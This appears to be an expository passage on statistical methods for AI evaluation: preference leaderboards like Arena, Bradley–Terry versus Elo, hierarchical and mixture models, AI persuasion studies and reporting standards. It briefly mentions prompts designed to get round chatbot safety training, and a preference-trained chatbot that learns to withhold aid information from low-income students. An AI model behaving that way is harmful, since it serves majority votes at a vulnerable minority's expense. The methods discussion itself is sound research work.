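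Some vulnerable people may also join a study and then drop out. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people enrolled in the ChatGPT trial and 981 finished. *Living with AI Companions* had 1,182 participants at the start and 439 a year later. Its statistical models correct for dropout, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. If the 2% whom a chatbot harmed all dropped out, the estimated average effect would be 0.05, no matter how many other people took part.

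## Preference rankings that represent few of the raters

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew who gave each answer. People who rank AI models by popularity often pool votes without knowing who cast them, so a model can come top even if few raters would put it first.

Arena, for example, fits the Bradley–Terry model to *pairwise* votes, each of which compares two answers to the same prompt. On the usual scale,

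probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes. A lead of 70 points means winning 60% of them, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The analyst chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

AI developers use the same model to train chatbots. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes how they fit a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use it to give the chatbot feedback during training. Whatever the pooled votes hide about the raters can therefore affect how a chatbot behaves as well as where it ranks on a leaderboard.

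### Three populations with the same win rate

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. Everyone might pick A six times in ten, or 60% of people might always pick A and 40% always pick B. In the second case, a platform could please many more people by offering both models. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes cannot distinguish these two populations, however many people vote. The votes could also come from a population in which 20% always pick A and the rest have no preference but choose at random because they have to pick one.

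| | Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 20% always pick A, 80% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that two people disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Chance that one person votes differently the second time | 48% | 0% | 40% |
| Persistent disagreement | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the same person to make the same comparison twice. Saravanan and colleagues count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and define *persistent disagreement* as the variance of people's own average votes. They show that

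persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two votes)

Two votes per person are enough for this estimate, although they reveal little about any particular person. The formula assumes that the second vote is a fresh judgement. If people remember their first vote and repeat it to be consistent, the estimate will be too high. Asking about a different prompt doesn't solve this, because the prompt might then be the reason for a change of vote. A "no preference" button would also help, because researchers could count the people who would otherwise choose at random.

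Arena already has a tie button, and it could collect repeated votes by showing people the same pair of answers again. But its early data contain few votes per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that a dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

Repeated votes from the same people can even reverse the conclusion about which model is better on average. Suppose 80% of people pick A 65% of the time, and the other 20% pick B 98% of the time. A wins 52.4% of the votes, but under the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Measured in log-odds, A's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 3.89 = −0.28, so B satisfies people more on average. If everyone picked A 52.4% of the time, the pooled votes would be the same, but A would be better.

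Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated votes needed for each person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average satisfaction between two models. In their simulations, one method needed an average of only 1 to 2.24 votes per person and task. This result depends on knowing exactly how the strength of a person's preference affects how consistently they vote.

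### Hidden context and the Borda count

Raters may disagree because of something the analyst never recorded, such as their income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. They prove that when hidden context affects the votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

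Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes consistently.

| Answer | Raters who put it first | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 0% | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, even though most raters put A first and A beats both other answers. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average equal to its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the last column. To match those averages, the fitted model has to mispredict the individual contests. It predicts that B will beat A in 63% of votes, but B wins 45%.

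B is a reasonable winner in some ways, since nobody puts it last and 45% of raters put A last. But without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. The order of two models on a leaderboard can therefore depend on which other models are on it.

The Borda count also does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against including it. A chatbot trained on those votes would learn to leave it out.

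Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from votes like these. The Bradley–Terry order matches average satisfaction under certain conditions, mainly that the unrecorded differences between raters affect every option in the same way. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Judging answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13% in the best case, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. The method can flag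 answers on which votes conflict, but it treats raters' inconsistency as another kind of hidden context, so it doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

### Individual rankings of Arena users

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, compared individual Arena users' rankings with the overall ranking. From a dataset with 13,383 users, they took the 115 who had voted at least 25 times and ranked the models separately for each person. They did this with the Bradley–Terry model and again with Elo, a rating system from chess. Elo starts every model at 1,000 points and updates the scores after each vote:

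winner's new score = old score + 32 × (1 − predicted chance of winning)

The loser's score falls by the same amount.

| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Range across users | −0.55 to 0.75 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
| Users whose correlation was statistically significant | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But how high would these correlations be if all 115 users had the same preferences? The users had an average of 59 prompts each, and the analysis covered 20 models. Since each vote involves two models, a typical model appeared in about six of a user's votes. A win rate based on six votes has a random error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between one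 user's win rates and the true ones would be

10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45

With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be 0.60. Ties and the many users with fewer than 59 votes would lower these figures, so the Elo result of 0.43 is not far from what we'd expect if everyone agreed.

The Bradley–Terry result is much lower than this calculation suggests, but differences in taste are unlikely to be the main reason. Both methods used the same votes, so real differences in taste should have lowered both correlations. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model captures individual preferences better, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. But each user's Elo scores came only from that user's votes, so smoothing would pull them towards the starting score of 1,000, not towards other people's preferences.

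A likelier explanation is that the Bradley–Terry model is unreliable with so few votes. If an AI model wins every vote it appears in, its best-fitting score is infinite, and the order of several such models depends on the software. If two sets of models are never compared with each other, the votes don't determine how one set ranks against the other. Elo avoids infinite scores because no vote can move a score by more than 32 points, but its results depend on the order of the votes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes that Arena's developers chose the Bradley–Terry model for this reason. Bradley–Terry may well be more stable than Elo with hundreds of thousands of votes and less stable with 59.

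Researchers could check for noise by splitting each user's votes at random into two halves and ranking the models from each. If a user's two rankings match each other no better than they match other users' rankings, the data give no evidence of personal taste. Gârbacea and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.48 for the Elo average, but this measures uncertainty about the average across users, not the noise in each user's ranking.

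They do have some evidence of real differences. They predicted individual Elo scores from the topics and writing style of people's prompts, with 35% less error than when they used the average scores for everyone. For Bradley–Terry scores, the error was 12% lower. However, they tested these predictions on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose between versions of the prediction method, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

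Even stable individual rankings might reflect people's questions more than their tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Because Arena's users write their own prompts, we can't easily separate the effect of their questions from the effect of their tastes. Someone choosing a model for personal use may not care about the difference, but it matters to a developer who wants to know what other users would prefer.

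*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages. Models' rankings varied greatly by language. Grok 4, for example, ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic. Models' scores were much more spread out within languages than in random groups of votes, so the differences between languages are probably not all noise. But they may reflect how well each model writes a language more than what speakers of that language like.

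Other figures in the paper are weaker evidence of disagreement. Moondra and colleagues calculate that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled out by an opposite vote on the same pair of models (the abstract says nearly two-thirds). But 80% would cancel out if every voter picked model A over model B 60% of the time. They also found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of votes, meaning that at least one of the five predicts the vote with enough confidence. The overall ranking covers 21%. However, a confident ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote, even if all the voters chose at random. The data did not identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish differences between people from one person's inconsistency.

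### What users would gain from a personal choice of model

Users can lose little by following the overall ranking even when their own differs a lot from it. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates this loss from about 115,000 Arena votes on English prompts. It models how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features of an answer, and how much these tastes vary. It then simulates 1,000 users and predicts how often they would prefer a personalised choice to an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

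| What the platform does | Predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Gives each user one model, after learning from 40 of the user's votes | 53% |
| Gives each user one model, with perfect knowledge of the user's tastes | 55% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro what this user likes (tested on 100 prompts) | 68% |

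For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model was not Gemini. Like Gârbacea and colleagues, the paper concludes that average rankings miss real differences between users. But even with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes, giving each user their best model would win only 55% of the time, so for many users that model must be only slightly better than Gemini.

Personalising the answer helps more than personalising the choice of model. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, for example, but an estimated 42% of users prefer one without, and a platform can leave out the table without switching models. Some of the gain from picking among ten answers comes from having more answers to choose from. An answer chosen to suit the user's tastes from ten Gemini answers would win 61% of the time.

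All these win rates are predictions from the fitted model, since nobody voted on the personalised answers. They also rest on the assumption that people's tastes persist. The analysis treats every vote as independent, so it cannot distinguish a person who always dislikes tables from one who disliked a table once. If much of the variation comes from one-off reactions, a platform could learn less from people's past votes, and the gains would be smaller.

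### Predicting raters from their groups

Evaluators who lack repeated votes might try to use demographic groups instead. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps predict people's toxicity labels for online comments. They had 111,780 labels from 5,002 Americans, an average of 22 per person. Their basic model learned from each person's own labels. They then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same relative sizes.

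The demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with gender and 62.4 with random groups. Groups can differ on average even when membership does little to predict an individual's labels, and assuming otherwise is the ecological fallacy. Demographics might still help more with people who have not labelled anything yet, since the basic model already had examples of each person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one trait at a time, so they could have missed the effects of combined traits.

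Researchers usually combine several people's labels by majority vote, which can produce a set of labels that nobody gave. Suppose three people each flag two of three comments as angry, and each leaves out a different comment. Every comment then gets two votes and is labelled angry, although nobody flagged all three.

In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels are harder for language models to reproduce. They gave six models 45 examples of text labelled for emotions or moral values, with either one person's labels or the majority's, and asked the models to label more text in the same way. The models generally reproduced the majority's labels less well than individuals' labels, and tended to do better with people who disagreed more with the majority. Of 24 correlations between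 a person's similarity to the majority and the model's performance or improvement, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive.

An evaluator who scores a model only against majority labels could therefore miss that the model agrees with a minority. But the study covered only 11 people, and the pattern did not clearly hold when the models reasoned before answering. Chochlakis and colleagues also conclude that majority labels explain only part of the models' poor performance on these tasks.

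### The case for a single ranking

Many decisions require a single model, as when a school buys one chatbot for all its pupils. If 60% of pupils always prefer A, 40% always prefer B, and they all care equally, A is the better purchase. A would also be the better purchase if every pupil preferred it six times in ten, so the school can decide without collecting repeated votes from each pupil.

A single overall ranking is also far more stable than individual rankings. Someone who followed a ranking based on 59 of their own votes could easily end up with a worse model than the overall winner, because the winner of a small sample often wins by chance. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that estimating each person's preferences separately takes a number of comparisons per person that grows slightly faster than the number of options. If there are many people and a few underlying tastes explain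 most of their choices, far fewer comparisons per person are enough. Pulling each noisy individual ranking towards the overall one also uses other people's votes to improve each person's ranking.

The top models on a leaderboard may also be so close that choosing the wrong one costs little. Moondra and colleagues report that in May 2026 only about 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena. By the formula above, the leader would beat the fiftieth model in just 57% of votes. (Their paper gives 53%, which would be a gap of about 21 points.)

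This defence is weakest when the minority has much more at stake than the majority. A college that chose an admissions chatbot by its win rate could pick one that never tells low-income students about the Pell Grant. It would do better to ask those students separately which answers they preferred and how much each one helped them.

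## Hierarchical models for people, items and groups

A separate estimate for every user, topic or subgroup is usually too noisy to rely on, while a single average hides the differences between them. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise that estimates all the people, items or groups together. It assumes that their effects come from a shared distribution, and it also estimates how spread out that distribution is. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) describe the main decision as how much information to share between units, and conclude that neither pooling everything nor fitting a separate model to every unit is generally adequate.

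### Building the equation

Suppose that people rate their support for various policies from 0 to 100. They rate some policies after an AI has argued for them, and others after a chat about something unrelated. The simplest model has one effect for everybody:

rating = baseline + β × AI + noise

AI is 1 if the person discussed the policy with the AI and 0 otherwise, and β is the average effect. If β is 7, this model treats any departure from a 7-point rise as noise. To let the effect vary, we add a term for the item, a term for the subgroup and a term for the person:

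rating = aᵢ + cⱼ + (β + uⱼ + gₖ + vᵢ) × AI + ε

Outside the brackets, aᵢ is how highly person i usually rates policies, cⱼ is how popular policy j is, and ε is noise. The brackets contain the AI's effect. For example, the AI might be 3 points less persuasive than average on pensions, 2 points more persuasive than average among adolescents, and 8 points less persuasive with one adolescent than with others. Its effect on that adolescent's view of pensions is then 7 − 3 + 2 − 8 = −2, although it moves adolescents in general 6 points towards its side on pensions.

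The model assumes that the item terms uⱼ follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates the curve's standard deviation, τ_item. It does the same for people with τ_person. If τ_item is zero, the AI is equally persuasive on every topic. Each term needs a different kind of data:

| Term | What it captures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| β | Average effect | Random assignment to the AI or a control condition |
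| uⱼ | Differences between items | Several people per item in both conditions |
| gₖ | Differences between subgroups | A trait recorded beforehand, with members of each subgroup in both conditions |
| vᵢ | Differences between people | Several answers from the same person in both conditions |
| ε | Everything else, including inconsistent answers | Repeated answers under the same condition |

Most persuasion experiments put each person in only one condition, so researchers can't tell vᵢ and ε apart. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, had a better design for this purpose because each participant played a learner with each system several times. The researchers fitted hierarchical regressions to avoid treating one person's repeated ratings as independent evidence.

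Even that design can't separate a person's reaction to a particular topic from noise. Doing so would take several conversations between the same person and the AI about the same topic, but by the second conversation the person has already heard the arguments.

The separation is easier for plain answers than for effects. If people answer the same questions twice, the covariance between a person's answers to *different* questions (after subtracting each question's average) measures the general tendency to answer high or low. The covariance between the two answers to the *same* question also includes the person's stable view of that question, so subtracting the first covariance from the second measures that view. The remaining variance is noise. Components like these were the basis for the earlier finding that people's stable views of particular questions matter far more than their general tendency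 to answer high or low.

### Test items as a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common habit in language research. Researchers would test people on a few dozen words and treat the people as a sample from a wider population, but treat the words as if no others existed. A result could then be statistically significant even though another set of words would have given a different one. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

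An AI evaluator makes the same mistake by testing persuasion on ten topics and then drawing conclusions about politics in general. The remedy is to treat both people and items as samples, using *crossed random effects*. "Crossed" means that each person sees several items and each item is seen by several people. In a balanced experiment where everyone discusses half of their topics with the AI,

variance of the average effect = τ²_person / people + τ²_item / items + 4σ² / answers

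where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that τ_person and σ are both 10 points, τ_item is 3.3, and each person rates ten topics. The 95% margins of error are:

| Design | Treating the topics as the only ones of interest | Treating the topics as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 10 topics | ±0.7 | ±2.2 |
| 10,000 people, the same 10 topics | ±0.2 | ±2.1 |
| 1,000 people, each given 10 of 40 topics | ±0.7 | ±1.3 |

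Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the uncertainty, because it comes from having only ten topics. Using forty topics reduces it much more and requires no extra answers.

The smaller margin is still correct for a claim about those ten topics alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). As ExecutiveGov summarises it, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The paper's hierarchical models for right-or-wrong answers also estimate each question's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source.

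### Partial pooling

Suppose an evaluator estimates the AI's effect separately on several hundred topics. The estimates average 7 points, with a standard deviation of 6, and each has a standard error of about 5. Much of the spread between topics must then be noise. Variances add when the noise is unrelated to the true effects, so

variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + variance of the noise

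36 = 11 + 25

The true effects therefore have a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3 points. The model uses this figure to decide how far to trust each estimate:

weight = 11 / (11 + 25) = 0.31

pooled estimate = 7 + 0.31 × (separate estimate − 7)

A topic with a separate estimate of −5 gets a pooled estimate of 7 + 0.31 × (−12), or about +3.3. This pull towards the average is *partial pooling*. It is weaker for topics with more data, as the table shows for a standard error of 2:

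| Separate estimate | Pooled, standard error of 5 | Pooled, standard error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

Moving the estimate from −5 to +3.3 is reasonable because an estimate that low probably reflects bad luck as well as a small effect, and the other topics show how much bad luck to expect. The pooled estimate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 9. There is about an 11% chance that the AI really moved people the wrong way on that topic.

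Pooling lowers the expected number of topics with a negative effect from 73 to about 10 out of 600. A bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 6 has 12% of its area below zero, compared with only 2% when the standard deviation is 3.3.

To estimate how many topics have a negative effect, the evaluator should add up each topic's probability of having one. This gives about 10 topics, although it doesn't show which ones. Counting the pooled estimates below zero would find almost none, because pooling leaves the estimates closer together than the true effects. Their standard deviation here is only 1.8.

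These results depend on accurate standard errors. If the standard errors were 4 points, the true standard deviation would be 4.5 and about 6% of topics would have negative effects. If they were 6 points, noise could explain all of the variation between topics.

### Effects on individual political issues

The numbers in this example resemble those from real experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political stances such as raising a tax or funding a service. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The control group chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. In the third study, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group.

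Hackenburg and colleagues report effects by model, prompt and training method, but not by stance. Their main regressions adjust for people's starting attitudes but have no item term. The missing item term hardly matters with 697 stances, as in the second and third studies. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3.3 points across stances, sampling the stances adds only about 0.13 points of standard error, compared with the published standard error of 0.43 for GPT-4o.

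The choice of stances could have mattered in the first study, where one round of conversations used only ten. Sampling ten would typically add about a point of standard error, well above the published 0.39. But among people who also answered a follow-up survey a month later, GPT-4o's effect was nearly the same with the ten stances (8.8 points) as with the much larger set (9.0 points).

Estimating the effect of each stance is much harder. The second and third studies had about 64 people per stance in the AI conditions but only 3.5 in the control group. The published standard errors imply that, after adjustment for starting attitudes, ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people the AI tried to persuade and 10 in the control group. The standard error for a typical stance is therefore roughly

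√(16²/64 + 10²/3.5) = √(4 + 28.6) = 5.7

An unsigned reanalysis of the public data estimates effects for 598 stances, ranging from −11.7 to +37.6 points. It reports that the AI backfired on 50 of them, about one in twelve. However, it includes stances with as few as three people in the control group. The lowest estimate depends on four control participants and the highest on five.

The separate estimates have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Subtracting the noise leaves a true standard deviation of about 2.4 points if the typical standard error is 5.7, or 3.6 if it is 5. With the weight of 0.31 from the example above, the lowest estimate would become about +1 and the highest about +16. The highest may be adjusted too much, because it is nearly five standard deviations above the average, which suggests that a bell curve doesn't fit well. But the reanalysis provides little evidence that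 the AI backfired on any particular stance.

Almost 90% of the noise in these estimates comes from the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues' allocation of participants suited their aim of comparing models and prompts. Researchers interested in stances could divide the same number of people equally between the two conditions, which would reduce the standard error to about 3.2. They could also partially pool the control group across stances. If people who chat about cats change their ratings by about the same amount on every stance, data from all 2,467 control participants could bring the standard error for each stance close to 2.

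The same figures can be used to roughly estimate how much the AI's effect varied between people. Assuming that the AI did not also make people's answers less consistent, the extra variation among those who talked to it implies that its effects have a standard deviation of √(16² − 10²), or about 12 points. This is larger than the average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions tested, and much larger than the differences between stances. If the effects followed a bell curve around that average, about 23% of people would have moved away from the AI's side. But the spread would be the same if most people barely moved and a minority moved a long way towards the AI's side.

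### Hierarchical models in current evaluations

Many AI evaluations already use hierarchical models, but often without letting the effect vary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same prompts under different conditions, such as with and without web search. Its statistical models include a *random intercept* for each prompt, like cⱼ in the equation, which allows some prompts to be harder than others. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a paper on AI-written explanations, includes a random intercept for each case that participants judged.

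A random intercept makes the comparison more precise, but only a *random slope*, like uⱼ, lets the effect differ between items. Suppose web search improves answers to half the prompts and worsens answers to the other half by the same amount. Fitting a model with only random intercepts would give an average effect near zero and no sign of the opposite effects. Adding the random slope requires answers to each prompt in both conditions, which evaluations like these already include.

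In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a package that makes it easier to fit hierarchical models to evaluation results, including results with few data points. It uses *Bayesian* statistics, which combine the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data.

The *beta-binomial model* is a common choice for questions with right and wrong answers. It gives each question its own probability of a correct answer, drawn from a shared beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. An average accuracy of 50% could mean that the AI gets every question right half the time, or that it always gets half the questions right and always fails the rest. The shared distribution distinguishes between these cases, and the difference matters to anyone who needs an AI agent to succeed at the same task many times in a row.

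*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used a version of this model to predict repeated success from a few attempts. If an AI solves a task five times out of five, and all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next sixty attempts is only 9%. Treating its measured success rate of 100% as its true rate would put that chance at 100%.

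Using five attempts per task, Tironi and colleagues predicted two measures of success over sixty attempts. On a large set of science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the naive method. On another dataset, with only 30 tasks, the error fell from 12.9 points to 4.8. When the AI had already made as many attempts as the measure required, direct calculation was more accurate than their model.

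Not everyone thinks evaluators should start with a hierarchical model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package with a mostly *frequentist* approach. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would give the right answer if researchers used it repeatedly. Arawjo tested methods in simulations, and the package chooses among them based on the type and amount of data. It compares conditions on the same items to remove noise from differences in difficulty. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

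Arawjo argues partly on practical grounds, citing a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics and noting that mixed models (another name for hierarchical models) are hard to fit to the small datasets typical of AI evaluation. An evaluator with 30 items who wants to know which of two systems is better on average may well be safer with evalstats. But an evaluator who wants to know how much the effect varies between items or people still needs a model with terms for that variation.

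### Few groups and strong priors

How precisely a hierarchical model can estimate the spread of effects across groups depends on the number of groups, not just the number of people. Suppose an AI's estimated effects in three age groups are 4, 7 and 10 points, each with a standard error of 2. The method used above puts the true standard deviation at about 2.2, but with only three groups, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 19. The prior then largely determines how much to pool. A prior that puts the standard deviation near 1 raises the estimate for the lowest group from 4 to 6.4, while one that puts it near 5 raises it only to 4.4.

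*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example in which priors change the conclusion. In a simulation, models A and B each answer half the questions correctly on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. A method without priors gives a 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy from 5.9 points in B's favour to 1 point in A's, so there is no clear difference. A beta-binomial model with strong priors gives an interval from 2.1 to 0.3 points in B's favour.

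The advantage for B came mainly from the priors. Longjohn and colleagues assumed an accuracy of about 52.5% for B and 50% for A, and gave each assumption as much weight as 4,000 questions. If we give both models A's prior instead, the interval runs from about 1 point in B's favour to 0.7 points in A's. Longjohn and colleagues present the result as a success for the hierarchical model because B was in fact better in the simulation. They used much weaker priors for their analysis of real benchmark data.

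An evaluator can check for this problem by repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors. Stating the prior also lets readers judge it. *Quality Without Usefulness* states its prior for the spread of its item effects on accuracy.

### Opposed camps and small harmed groups

Hierarchical models usually assume that people's individual effects follow a bell curve, which can hide opposite effects. In population B, described earlier, the AI moves half the people up 10 points and half down 10. A hierarchical model with enough data per person would correctly estimate an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 10. But a bell curve with those values puts 38% of people within 5 points of zero, where there is actually nobody. A reader would picture many people who were barely affected, instead of two groups affected in opposite directions.

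A *mixture model* replaces the single bell curve with two or more, each with its own centre, spread and share of the population. One way to fit it is as follows:

1. Guess the centre, spread and share of each curve.
2. Calculate the probability that each person belongs to each curve, given that person's data.
3. Re-estimate the curves, counting each person towards each curve in proportion to those probabilities.
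4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For population B, the result would be one curve centred near +10 and another near −10, if the data on each person were good enough.

Mixtures can also help when partial pooling would hide a small harmed group. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for 98% of users and lowers it by a full standard deviation for the other 2%. The true effects have a standard deviation of only about 0.15, so a model with a single bell curve treats a large estimated fall as mostly noise. Suppose that one user's separate estimate is −1.0, which happens to be exactly right:

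| Standard error of the user's estimate | Pooled estimate, single bell curve | Pooled estimate, mixture | Probability of harm, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.11 | 16% |
| 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.99 | 99% |

With the more precise data, the mixture correctly identifies this user as harmed, while the single bell curve shrinks the estimated harm by three-quarters. Neither model helps much with the less precise data. The mixture in this calculation also uses the true size of the harmed group and the true effects. A real evaluator would have to estimate these, and the estimates could be poor if the sample included few harmed people.

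The evaluator must also decide how many curves to use. Tironi and colleagues allowed between one and four in their benchmark models and chose the number using the *Bayesian information criterion*, which rewards a closer fit but penalises each extra parameter. With five attempts per task, a single curve scored best every time on the science questions. Two kinds of question could still exist, with too little data to justify a second curve.

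An evaluator can also make the opposite error and infer groups that don't exist, because two curves may fit a lopsided distribution better than one even when the population isn't divided. Bi and colleagues warn that a class found by a model is not necessarily a distinct population. An evaluator could check whether the same classes appear in new data, and whether people assigned to the harmed class in one period do badly again in the next.

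If researchers have recorded who may be vulnerable, they can give that group its own average effect in the model, without needing a mixture model to find the group. This keeps the group's estimate from being pulled towards everyone else's, and researchers can recruit enough of its members to estimate the effect well. Choosing the amount of pooling by the model's average predictive accuracy would not protect this group because, as Bi and colleagues point out, good average predictions can hide errors for a small subgroup.

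## Standards for analysing and reporting influence and preference evaluations

Evaluators need to plan much of the analysis before they collect data, because no statistical model can make up for missing records of people's starting views.

Published guidance already covers part of what these evaluations need. Medical researchers use the CONSORT checklist to report randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists its current 30 items, and *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* adapts the previous version to social and psychological trials. In AI, Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) was an early call to report standard errors with benchmark scores. The closest match to influence evaluations is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for experiments that give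 a random half of participants access to an AI. The guidelines focus on human performance, such as whether AI helps people write code, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

This guidance covers subgroups but barely addresses opposite effects within a subgroup or which direction of change to count as positive. A standard for influence evaluations needs extra steps, which are inferences from the evidence that opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

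### Before collecting data

1. State the claim in one sentence. *Principles and Guidelines* already has a template for this, which names the population, the AI condition, the outcome, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the study period. The sentence should also say whether the claim is about a population, a subgroup or individuals. For simulated participants, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, require something similar.
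2. Fix the direction that counts as positive. This is an inference. Existing guidelines ask researchers to predict the direction of the average effect, but not to choose a direction for each person. In the experiment on sycophantic advice, an average change of about zero concealed shifts of about 0.1 standard deviations in each camp. An evaluator who chose the direction afterwards could pick whichever number was more convenient.
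3. Record starting views before assigning people to the AI or a control condition. Both CONSORT-SPI and *Principles and Guidelines* recommend collecting baseline data. It separates the camps, and it also makes estimates more precise. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the estimated effect. That is worth as much as recruiting 2.8 times as many people.
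4. Draw the items from a described list, and give different people different items. This is an inference from the earlier calculation in which forty topics gave a much smaller margin of error than ten, with no extra answers.
5. Repeat some measurements. This is also an inference. The control group's two ratings show how much answers vary without the AI. A claim about individuals needs several periods per person in each condition, but, as Bi and colleagues point out, extra measurements on the same people do not replace extra people when the claim is about a population.
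6. Name the subgroups. Existing guidance is clear on this. Kutzner and colleagues add that the decision at stake should determine the subgroups. For an electricity tariff meant to shift when people charge their cars, they suggest that having a private charging point probably matters more than demographics. For a chatbot, loneliness or trust in AI may matter more than age.
7. Set the smallest effect and the smallest harm that would matter, then choose the sample size. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting such thresholds in advance.

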